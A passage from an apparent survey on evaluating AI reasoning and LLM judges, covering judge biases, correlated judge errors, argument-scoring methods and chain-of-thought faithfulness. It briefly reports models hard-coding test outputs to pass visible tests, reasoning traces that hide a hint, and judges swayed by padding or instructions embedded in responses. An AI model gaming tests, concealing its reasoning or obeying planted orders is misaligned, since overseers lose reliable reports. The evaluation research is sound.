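Other cases contain real errors. To qualify for a benefit, an applicant's father had to have received treatment and probably been discharged from the army for a disability. The facts said only that he had served and lost a leg. The model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged", which the facts do not establish. It still correctly concluded that there was not enough evidence, because nothing mentioned treatment. Zhao and colleagues found at least one misjudged condition in 1,237 of about 4,200 correct decisions with incomplete justifications, so at least that many justifications were unsound by the reference, not just brief.

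Asking for more complete reasoning hardly helped. When the prompt told the models to assess every condition and rule in the trace, the average gap fell from 40.1% to 38.1%, or to 38.8% with a form to fill in. This may be because models often ignore instructions about the trace, as the *ReasonIF* results indicate.

### How the judges compared with the verifier

Zhao and colleagues had fifteen language-model judges and three reward models score the same responses without the reference justification, then measured how often a complete justification scored higher than an incomplete one. Guessing would give 50%. Over all responses, GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 70.5%. Among responses with correct decisions, its result fell to 56.0%, and the best of the eighteen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reached 57.3%. Much of the judges' apparent skill at assessing justifications therefore came from noticing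 wrong decisions.

With a pass mark chosen on separate data, GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 96% of the complete justifications but rejected only 9% of the incomplete ones that came with correct decisions. That gives a Youden's J of 0.05, so its pass rate would be nearly the same whether most justifications were complete or incomplete. For the case of the lost leg, three other judges put the probability that the justification was complete at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98.

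The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage because they had to work out the required conditions themselves and were marked wrong for accepting a valid shortcut, although their rubric included a warning about this. The verifier can also make mistakes. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the verifier's on 87.1%, with a kappa of 0.74. They used the same reference justifications as the verifier, so the audit supports how the verifier applied its definition, but not the definition itself.

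Zhao and colleagues also trained a judge on the verifier's labels, starting from Qwen3.5-9B. Among correct decisions, it ranked a complete justification above an incomplete one 69.2% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the same model trained only on whether decisions were correct. Its score was still 66.8% against the human labels, which suggests that it didn't just learn patterns specific to the verifier's labels. It accepted 84% of the complete justifications but caught only 34% of the incomplete ones, which is still much better than GPT-6.1 Sol.

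### What to report when the scores diverge

Separate averages do not show how often responses both obey the instruction and reason soundly. If 80% of responses obey the instruction and 70% have sound reasoning, the share with both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. An evaluator should therefore count the responses with each combination. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) does this for answers and traces in grade-school mathematics. It reports the accuracy, the share of problems with both a correct answer and a valid trace, and that share divided by the accuracy.

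Merging the scores into one number loses this information. The ticket response meets all its constraints and two of its three steps are sound, for an average of 0.83. A response with flawless reasoning that broke one of three constraints would get the same score but need a different fix.

The evaluator should report separate counts for easy and hard questions, since difficulty can make unrelated scores rise and fall together. The evaluator should also state whether the reasoning check requires full coverage or just a sufficient argument, and whether it applies to the raw trace, a summary or the explanation in the response. If the trace is hidden, the evaluator can't tell whether it followed the instruction or was sound, even if the response scores well.

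## Do different automated scores agree with one another?

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often check an automated score against other automated scores. They can compare one judge's scores on different criteria, the results of different methods, or the verdicts of different judges. High agreement is some evidence that the scores are right, but two scores can also agree because they contain the same error.

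### One judge, several criteria

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how typos and other small changes to a question affect a model's answer. They also had GPT-5 grade Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning on multiple-choice questions. In a single call, GPT-5 gave scores from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, completeness of the steps, clarity, justification of the answer and overall quality. All these scores correlated with one another at 0.9 or more, so the researchers kept only the overall score.

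This could be a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate score. But some traces may also have been good on every measure and others bad on every measure. A trace that breaks off halfway is missing steps, and it is probably also hard to follow and fails to justify its answer. A few traces like this can produce a high correlation. Suppose 95 of 100 traces average 92 for both completeness and clarity, with a standard deviation of 3 and no relation between the two scores. The other five traces vary by the same amount but average 42 on both. The correlation over all 100 traces is then 0.93. The average score is 89.5, close to the 89 that GPT-5 gave for overall quality when the questions were unaltered.

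The prompt may also have contributed to the agreement between scores. Romanou and colleagues removed the final answer from each trace but showed the judge the correct one, so a wrong result could have lowered every score despite an instruction to ignore it. This also makes it hard to interpret their finding that traces with correct answers scored higher.

Changing one quality of a trace and leaving the others alone can help distinguish a halo from real quality. In the ticket response, replacing the false price in step 2 with the true reason for rejecting ticket A should raise the groundedness score but not the clarity score. If the clarity score also rises, the judge has a halo.

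*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses small edits to test whether seven judges detect when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits were harmless, such as reordering the clauses. Others changed the correct verdict, such as replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins". Human annotators decided which edits were which. The researchers set the judges' thresholds so that at least 90% of verdicts would stay the same after harmless edits. In the test, 94.5% did, but verdicts changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The experiment covers one criterion, but using the same method with several would show which scores change together.

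Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran a different test on school essays by scoring each criterion in a separate call. The essays stay the same, so any drop in the correlation between criteria must come from the scoring procedure. Sunkavalli first removed the part of the correlation that a statistical model attributed to each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity. For six cheaper judges, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 with separate calls. Scoring the criteria together therefore seems to cause some halo, at least for essays.

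The raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the study's twelve judges, but they would have exaggerated the problem because good writers tend to be good at several things. Human raters also show a halo effect. On two sets of English essays, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two trained human raters, though Sunkavalli considers the question open because an earlier comparison suggested the opposite.

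Romanou and colleagues ran neither test, so we don't know why their four scores moved together. Keeping only one was still sensible, because scores that rise and fall together are not separate pieces of evidence.

### Is an evaluator that is good at one criterion good at another?

Lee and Hockenmaier used published results to compare how well the same evaluators did on different criteria. Each data point is one evaluator, with its performance on one criterion plotted against its performance on another, so the results are not correlations between two scores for the same step.

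| Criteria | Source of the results | Relationship across evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness and validity | REVEAL, commonsense questions | Weak |
| Validity and coherence | PRMBench, mathematics | Strong |
| Validity and utility | ProcessBench, and picking the best of several solutions | Moderate (*R*² = 0.69) |

An *R*² of 0.69 means performance on one criterion accounts for 69% of the variation in performance on the other, a correlation of 0.83. Process reward models trained on utility labels were worse at finding invalid steps than models trained from the same starting point on validity labels. Training on examples filtered by both criteria produced a strong model.

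The strong relationship between validity and coherence on PRMBench doesn't make them interchangeable. The comparison uses contradictions between steps to represent validity and missing premises to represent coherence. A capable evaluator will probably find more of both faults than a weak one, even if no step has both. On REVEAL, the relationship between groundedness and validity is weak, so good results on groundedness are little reason to trust an evaluator on validity.

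### Scoring the form of an argument

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the form of an argument without checking whether its statements are true. It uses a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a *claim* rests on *grounds*, and a *warrant* explains why the grounds support the claim. In step 2 of the ticket response, the claim is that ticket A is ruled out, and the grounds are its supposed price of €68. The unstated warrant is that the ticket has to cost less than €60. The scheme also has labels for support for a warrant, hedges such as "probably", and counterarguments. Kim and Yang added two more for sentences in which a model monitors or evaluates its own work.

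A small classifier gives each sentence one or more labels, or none. Its average F1 against human labels on 400 sentences was 0.67, and it did worst on warrants, at 0.55. A program then combines two measures:

TRACE = 0.7 × *V* + 0.3 × *C*

*V* measures how closely each sentence's labels match an approved combination, averaged over the sentences. *C* depends on the order of the labels:

*C* = ½ × [1 + (good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions]

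Transitions from a warrant to a claim are good, those from one hedge to another are bad, and all others are neutral.

Step 2 would get the full 1.0 for *V* whatever price it contained, because a claim with its grounds is an approved combination. If the model had written that ticket A was "probably" out, only two of the three labels would match and the step would get 0.67, so the hedge would lower the response's score more than the false price does.

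Kim and Yang applied TRACE to 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.74 between its scores and accuracy. Each data point is one model's average on one benchmark, so differences in difficulty alone could produce the correlation if models hedge more on hard questions. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 got 92% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32%, but their average TRACE scores were 0.581 and 0.582. The correlation would probably be lower on new data, because Kim and Yang tried many sets of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy on these benchmarks.

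TRACE was also compared with a judge, GPT-4.1, which chose between responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to questions from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 chose the response with the higher TRACE score in 64.4% of the mathematics comparisons, 55.8% of the coding ones and 50.0% of the creative writing ones, where guessing would give 50%. The mathematics percentages are consistent with a sample of 87 comparisons, which would put the 95% interval for TRACE at roughly 54% to 74%, above chance.

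But picking the response with the shorter reasoning would have matched GPT-4.1 about as often as TRACE did. Kim and Yang found that picking the longer one matched GPT-4.1 in only 36.8% of the 87 mathematics comparisons. If there were no ties, picking the shorter one would have matched in 63.2%, one comparison fewer than TRACE. TRACE and GPT-4.1 may have agreed largely because both favored the response with less reasoning, or because both favored the same model. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that either detects sound arguments.

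### When judges make the same mistakes

Evaluators use panels of judges in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. Suppose three judges each make the right call on 80% of responses, and the majority decides whether the reasoning is sound. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time, so two of the judges add nothing. Suppose instead that all three are right or wrong together on a random 39% of responses, and that their errors are independent on the rest. Any two judges' errors then have a correlation of 0.39.

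| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 89.6% | 85.9% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 11.7% |

The majority's accuracy falls by less than 4 points, but a unanimous verdict is more than seven times as likely to be wrong.

The correlation of 0.39 is a real figure from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people served as the correct label. Kohli used a formula from survey sampling to convert the average correlation *r* between *k* judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

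effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

With a correlation of *r* = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes and three are worth 1.7. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel, though a developer would need labelled data to identify that judge. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different companies and 0.44 between judges from the same company. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

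Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided, and the models may all apply a stricter definition of "follows". But ambiguity can't explain all of the errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where the preferred response is known.

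The judges in this study are all older than the best models of late 2026, and none of the tasks involved finding a faulty step. Shared errors may matter less when judges look for faulty steps, since the Reasoning Jury found many more faults by pooling its jurors' lists than by taking a majority vote.

Judges can also rank responses similarly but disagree about how good they are. In Sunkavalli's study, all twelve judges' scores for Portuguese essays correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet on a 1,000-point scale, the judge with the highest scores averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the judge with the lowest averaged 189 below. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. A developer who kept the same pass mark after the upgrade would fail many more essays of the same quality.

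### When is agreement a sign that the scores are right?

Agreement between evaluators is good evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had one of them been wrong. In the three-judge example, a unanimous verdict has a 98.5% chance of being right if the judges' errors are independent, but only 88% if they are correlated, compared with 80% for a single judge. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items when it was unanimous and 63.1% when it was not. A developer could therefore send the disputed cases to human reviewers first, but would also need to check a sample of the unanimous ones, because they contain the mistakes that all the judges share.

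A detailed marking scheme can lead judges to agree even when they are wrong. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) had four judges from OpenAI and Google use checklists to mark 250 answers to questions about images. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, partly because the answers were spread evenly from very poor to very good. This is good evidence that the judges read the checklists in the same way. But if a checklist for the ticket request wrongly gave ticket A's price as €68, all four judges might accept step 2. To guard against such errors, Choi and colleagues had people check the checklists. They also had people rate one judge's marking. In the study of legal reasoning, where no checklist settled how thorough an argument was, the judges agreed more closely with one another than with people.

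Evaluators can easily test whether agreement between judges is evidence of correctness by adding an error to a response. If an evaluator changes a correct price to a false one and every judge's score stays the same, their agreement on the original response is no evidence that the price was right.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are likely to fail in different ways. A program that looks up ticket A's price in the table is unaffected by how well the explanation is written. A judge can misread a number, but a bug in the program's code won't affect its verdict. If both reject step 2 because the price should be €48, and both are wrong, the most likely cause is an error in the table.

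## What misleads a judge, and does reasoning before scoring help?

Some errors that judges share come from features of a response that have little to do with its quality, such as its position in the prompt or its length. Researchers measure a feature's effect either by changing it and seeing whether the verdict changes, or by comparing the judge's choices with people's.

### Order of presentation

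Swapping the order of two responses should not change which one a judge chooses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,205 pairs in seven languages, with twelve judges from 2025 or earlier. A judge got +1 each time it chose the first response, −1 each time it chose the second, and 0 for a tie. The average was +0.14 over all twelve judges and +0.48 for the worst, Qwen2.5-7B.

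A judge's verdicts can depend on order even when its average is near zero. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01, but 32% of its verdicts changed after the swap, with the changes favoring neither position overall. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00, and only 13% of its verdicts changed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, use a stricter measure, which counts a judge as right only if it picks the better response in both orders. This mixes the effect of order with ordinary mistakes, but the two can be separated by comparing the measure with the judge's accuracy across all verdicts. On 139 hard pairs, GPT-4o-mini was right in 51.1% of its verdicts and right in both orders on 38.8% of the pairs, so it was right in only one order on about 2 × (51.1 − 38.8) = 25% of the pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 10%.

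The seven judges ranked in a similar order on the strict measure across six benchmarks, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.87, so a judge that is more stable than others on one set of pairs will probably be more stable on another. Evaluators who run each pair in both orders can treat a verdict that changes with the order as a tie.

### Length and polish

Longer responses are often better, so choosing them is not necessarily a bias. On the same pairs, people chose the longer response 60.2% of the time, and the judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study chose it 64.9% of the time. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was close to zero when the responses were similar in length and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Long and short responses also differ in content, so the judges may have been reacting to something other than length.

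Li and colleagues controlled for content by pairing a correct answer with a version containing one planted error. In one test, they padded the wrong version to about twice its length with irrelevant material. In another, they rewrote the text in a formal style without changing its length much. A judge passed an item if it chose correctly both before and after the change. Llama-3.3-70B passed 73.9% of items with formal wording but only 32.2% with padding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84.7% in both tests. At least one of the seven judges got each of these 245 items wrong, so the rates would be higher on ordinary pairs. Llama's gap still suggests that padding misleads it much more than formal wording does.

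A well-written answer can also mislead a judge by omitting a necessary qualification, as the wrong answer did in 30 of the 139 hard pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge across all 139 pairs, but it chose correctly on only 36.7% of these 30, below the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as 52%.

A judge that does well on ordinary response pairs can do worse when someone has deliberately added misleading features. JudgeBench is a set of response pairs with objectively correct labels, and JudgeBench-Pro is an adversarial version of it. Averaged over three measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.0 points lower on JudgeBench-Pro than on JudgeBench, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.9 points lower.

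### Does a judge favor its own writing?

A model that picks its own response over another model's may be biased, or its response may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), dealt with this by using the verdicts of three other models as a stand-in for true quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models with a different method:

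1. Each model answers the same 100 questions.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are not among the 20, score every response from 0 to 10. Two responses count as equally good if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25.
3. Each model compares its own responses with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The result is the share of pairs in which it picks its own response both times.
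4. As a baseline, the model compares equally good responses by two *other* models. The researchers designate one of them as the target, and the result is the share of pairs in which the model picks the target both times.
5. The bias is the first share minus the second.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias toward other models' responses, at −0.229 (0.193 − 0.422). Eight of the 20 models favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three were close to zero.

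Being able to recognize quality did not prevent bias. Thirteen models chose correctly on at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality. Six of them favored their own responses by more than 0.08, and four favored other models' responses by more than 0.08.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove a judge's general preference for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either response in a baseline pair can be the target, so a judge that picks the same response after the order is swapped will have picked the target about half the time, whatever its preferences. The baseline is therefore roughly half the share of stable verdicts. It corrects for judges that change their verdicts with the order, but not for style preferences. A judge that favors bulleted lists and writes them would get a positive score even if it favored everyone else's lists just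 as much. One that favors long answers but writes short ones would get a negative score.

The definition of equal quality is also imperfect, since the two scoring models' scores correlated at only 0.66. The method provides good evidence that many models treat their own responses differently from others that seem equally good, but it can't show whether they do so because the responses are their own.

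Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own and related models' responses by comparing each judge's choices with those of people and other judges. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favored the related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's responses was the largest. But GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10.0 points and disfavored GPT-4's by 7.0, so judges do not reliably favor models from their own family. The effect was strongest in judgments of overall quality and naturalness and weakest in judgments of safety.

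Models may prefer their own responses partly because they recognize their own writing. Mahbub and Feng report in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that leading judges can pick out their own responses even without labels. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but paraphrasing the whole text could undo that reduction, so surface wording is not the only cause.

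The simplest precaution is to use a judge that is unrelated to the models under test. When that isn't possible, the judge can compare the responses on five qualities and prefer the one that wins on most of them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this reduced the bias of four self-favoring models by an average of 31.5%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first was less reliable and sometimes increased the bias slightly.

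### What changes when the judge sees the trace?

A reasoning trace gives the judge more evidence about an answer, but also more text that could mislead it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, April 2026) tested judges on the same answers with and without the trace. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and wrote no reasoning of their own.

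In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The table shows the share of its wrong answers that each judge accepted and the share of its right answers that each judge rejected, both calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Wrong accepted: answer only | Wrong accepted: with trace | Right rejected: answer only | Right rejected: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
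| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The trace made the weaker judges, Qwen and Llama, accept many more wrong answers. Qwen's verdicts were correct 58.2% of the time without the trace and 33.2% with it. Accuracy rose with the trace for Claude, from 75.8% to 84.0%, and for DeepSeek, from 63.4% to 76.2%. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the trace as evidence.

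This conclusion overstates the benefit to Claude, which became stricter with right and wrong answers alike. That raised its overall accuracy because most of the answers were wrong, but its balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, fell from 81% to 74%. GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 77%, and only DeepSeek's rose, from 73% to 76%. These figures rest on just 116 right answers, and "uncertain" can express doubt rather than rejection, but they only weakly support the idea that strong judges benefit from the trace.

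On grade-school mathematics, access to the reasoning trace made the judge look better than it was. Qwen3-8B got 94.0% of the problems right, and as a judge with access to the trace it accepted 99.0% of the answers. Because most of the answers were right, accepting nearly all of them raised its accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, although it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9% when it had the trace.

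Strong judges also accepted many more wrong answers when the traces came from a stronger model. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the factual questions, seeing the trace raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 12% to 63% for Claude and from 17% to 87% for GPT-4o. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong.

They also altered traces without changing the answers. Adding four true but irrelevant sentences at the start, about subjects such as the Earth's orbit, cut the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%. Adding the same sentences at the end cut it only to 39.2%. False sentences usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them did not always increase the effect. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of the answers when the trace contained one false sentence and 23.4% when it contained the most.

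### Should the trace affect a verdict on the answer at all?

Tu and colleagues close by asking whether a judge should reject a correct answer because of a false step in its reasoning. One view is that it should not, because the judge's task is to decide whether the answer is correct. Ticket B is the right ticket, so on this view it would be a mistake to reject it because of the false price in step 2.

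The other view is that a judge often doesn't know the right answer, and the trace can provide clues. One of the study's examples is a question about who appeared in a music video. In the trace, the model connected the song with the wrong album and used phrases such as "I believe" in arriving at a name. A judge that doesn't know who was in the video has good reason to doubt that name.

The second view seems right when the judge has no better way to check the answer. If the judge has an answer key or a price table, the trace adds little and can mislead it. Without one, ignoring the trace would discard useful evidence, but the judge has to weigh that evidence correctly, and the judges in this study often did not. The answer can also bias how a judge scores the reasoning, which outcome isolation addresses by hiding the answer during that scoring.

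Tu and colleagues also doubt that a judge can assess reasoning if it can't tell whether the answer is correct, because checking every step takes more knowledge and skill than checking the answer. This is plausible for a difficult proof, but some steps are much easier to check than the answer. For example, a judge can confirm that ticket A costs €48 without working out which ticket is best.

### Do judges that reason at length do better?

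*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compared four open reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Each cell gives the direct model's score, then the reasoning model's.

| Pair of judges | JudgeBench | Reversal rate | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2 → 80.5 | 87.8 → 95.2 | 76.5 → 79.0 | 81.3 → 65.0 |
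| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 60.4 → 79.8 | 83.2 → 91.1 | 67.7 → 79.3 | 82.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct → thinking | 74.0 → 83.9 | 95.7 → 97.4 | 59.3 → 83.1 | 81.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, direct → thinking | 79.5 → 82.4 | 82.5 → 91.2 | 64.6 → 77.6 | 80.0 → 75.0 |

The reasoning models were more accurate on JudgeBench in three of the four pairs, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception because it did badly on knowledge questions. On RewardBench, all four reasoning models did better, by 1.4 to 3.9 points.

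The reversal rate measures whether a judge follows the evaluation instructions it is given. Huang and colleagues collected pairs in which one response was better overall but the other was better on a single quality, such as brevity. They asked the judge which response was better overall, then which was better on that quality alone. Among the pairs where the judge's overall choice was correct, the reversal rate is the share where it then switched to the other response. The rate was higher for every reasoning model. Reasoning models often follow a user's constraints less reliably, but these judges repeatedly checked the evaluation instructions while reasoning. Three of the four were also better at resisting orders to the judge written into a response.

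BiasBench contains pairs in which the worse response has an appealing surface, such as greater length or more concrete detail. All four reasoning models did worse on it. Huang and colleagues think this is because the models tend to go through a list of qualities, and a response can do well on many of them without doing what the user asked. The benchmark is small. Its scores mostly move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests 80 items, in which case the two Qwen3 models lost only three and four items. The losses for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, thirteen and twelve items, are more convincing.

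### Planning before judging

Huang and colleagues' remedy is *PlanJudge*, in which the judge starts with a plan that separates primary criteria from secondary ones, then follows it to evaluate the responses. The plan can be one the researchers designed for that type of problem, one the judge writes, or a combination of the two.

With the combined plan, DeepSeek-R1's score on BiasBench rose from 65.0 to 97.5 and QwQ-32B's rose from 67.5 to 95.0. Their accuracy on RewardBench also rose slightly. The method helped direct models too: DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 81.3 to 98.8.

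Plans the judges wrote without human guidance were less effective. They raised DeepSeek-R1's score only to 81.3 and lowered Qwen2.5-32B's from 82.5 to 75.0. Much of the improvement therefore depends on guidance from people who knew which biases they wanted to prevent. PlanJudge adds little enough overhead to be worth trying, but the near-perfect scores may not carry over to biases its designers did not consider.

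### Small judges and the cost of reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench in September 2025, with reasoning switched on or off. These are the results for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged over the benchmark's four categories:

| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 79.1% | 1.0× |
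| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Reasoning first | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning was more accurate than worked examples and took much less computation. On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric helped more, raising accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was too weak to judge well, and its accuracy stayed below 50% on the safety questions and the harder chat questions.

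Reasoning also made the larger judge more likely to keep its verdict, from 83.4% to 91.3% of the time when the responses were swapped, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse response was lengthened. The second result seems to contradict BiasBench, where reasoning made judges more susceptible to surface appeal. The difference may come from the tasks, because Jayarao and colleagues tested length only on questions with verifiable answers, where a judge that reasons can check which response is right. When a request has no definite answer, reasoning may just give the judge more qualities to reward.

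Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. Reasoning helped Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters most in mathematics and coding, but made little difference or lowered accuracy on safety and knowledge. It sometimes led judges to consider irrelevant factors. Larger judges benefited less because they already did better without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a *router*, a small program that decides for each comparison whether reasoning is worthwhile.

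Other results are also mixed. *PRIMEAPE* asked for a short rationale before each verdict, not the long reasoning that a model like DeepSeek-R1 produces. When the judge assessed five criteria in one call, rationales raised its average F1 by 1.4 points, but mainly because the three weakest judges returned readable verdicts more often. Six of the other nine got worse. When each criterion had its own call, rationales lowered the average by 1.5 points. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made weaker judges much less consistent on hard items, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

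A reasoning judge can also do only slightly better than a simpler method. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose among several answers to each of 500 grade-school problems. It was right on 56.8%, compared with 55.8% for taking the most common answer.

Reasoning before scoring is worthwhile when the judge has something definite to check, such as a calculation. For judgments of taste or policy, a clear rubric seems a better use of effort.

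### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge's written reasons are useful to a developer only if they identify what is good or bad about a response. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by breaking people's explanations of their preferences into separate points. Each judge listed its reasons, usually five, and another model matched each reason to at most one human point. The score, *rationale consistency*, is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons matched.

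In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini correctly chose the second response. o3's reasoning included three of the four points humans made, and it mentioned that the first response exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3-mini's reasoning included none of the four points. It favored the second response for its emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters", apparently without counting the characters.

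o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate over the whole benchmark, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. A judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the human annotator left out, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were wrong. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the score itself, since both were compared with the same human-written lists of reasons. The choice of model for matching the reasons hardly affected the scores.

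A judge can also argue well for a wrong verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the judges' rationales without the responses and asked which response each rationale favored. When the judge's verdict differed from the human label, readers identified the judge's choice from 87% of the rationales and chose the human-preferred response for only 2%. The human labels came from one annotator each, so some of these verdicts may have been defensible. But a rationale that fits its verdict is not evidence that the verdict is right. A developer reviewing a judge's work has to check its reasons against the response itself.

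## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A judge with the price list can tell that step 2 of the ticket response is false, but not whether the false price is why the model rejected ticket A. An argument's soundness depends on what it says, which the judge can read. The text is only indirect evidence of whether the argument is faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

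Sound reasoning can be unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes an algebra problem that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, choosing option E. When given a hint that the answer was B, which was correct, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. A judge would have no reason to mark it down. The hint may not have caused the change, though, because the model solved 59% of the problems in this group on a second attempt without a hint.

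Flawed reasoning can also be faithful. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing visible tests. In one example, the trace and the final program both contain a table of the test inputs and their expected outputs. The program fails on any other input, but the trace shows how it passes the tests. A model with ordinary training submitted the same kind of table after a trace that covered only empty inputs and error handling.

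### Which steps changed the answer?

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how each step in a model's solution affected its chance of reaching its original answer. They had the model finish the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compared the share of completions that reached that answer. In one geometry solution, a reader could hardly tell which of two similar remarks mattered. The model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which made no difference to the share. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

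Judges had the same difficulty. In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps had a clear effect, and even the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, was far from finding them reliably. Training helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% had a clear effect when the final answer was wrong, compared with only 8% to 16% when it was right.

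A step with no measured effect may still be part of how the model reached its answer. If a model can reach the answer from any point in a calculation, every step will have a measured effect of zero, including the steps the model used.

### Changing or removing steps

In another kind of test, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023, an evaluator edits the trace and has the model answer again. The evaluator can insert a mistake, delete a step, paraphrase the text or cut the reasoning short. If the answer stays the same, the evaluator takes this as a sign that the model did not rely on the altered part.

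One version deletes each of the *T* steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

score = (1/*T*) × Σ |*P*(answer | whole trace) − *P*(answer | trace without step *i*)|

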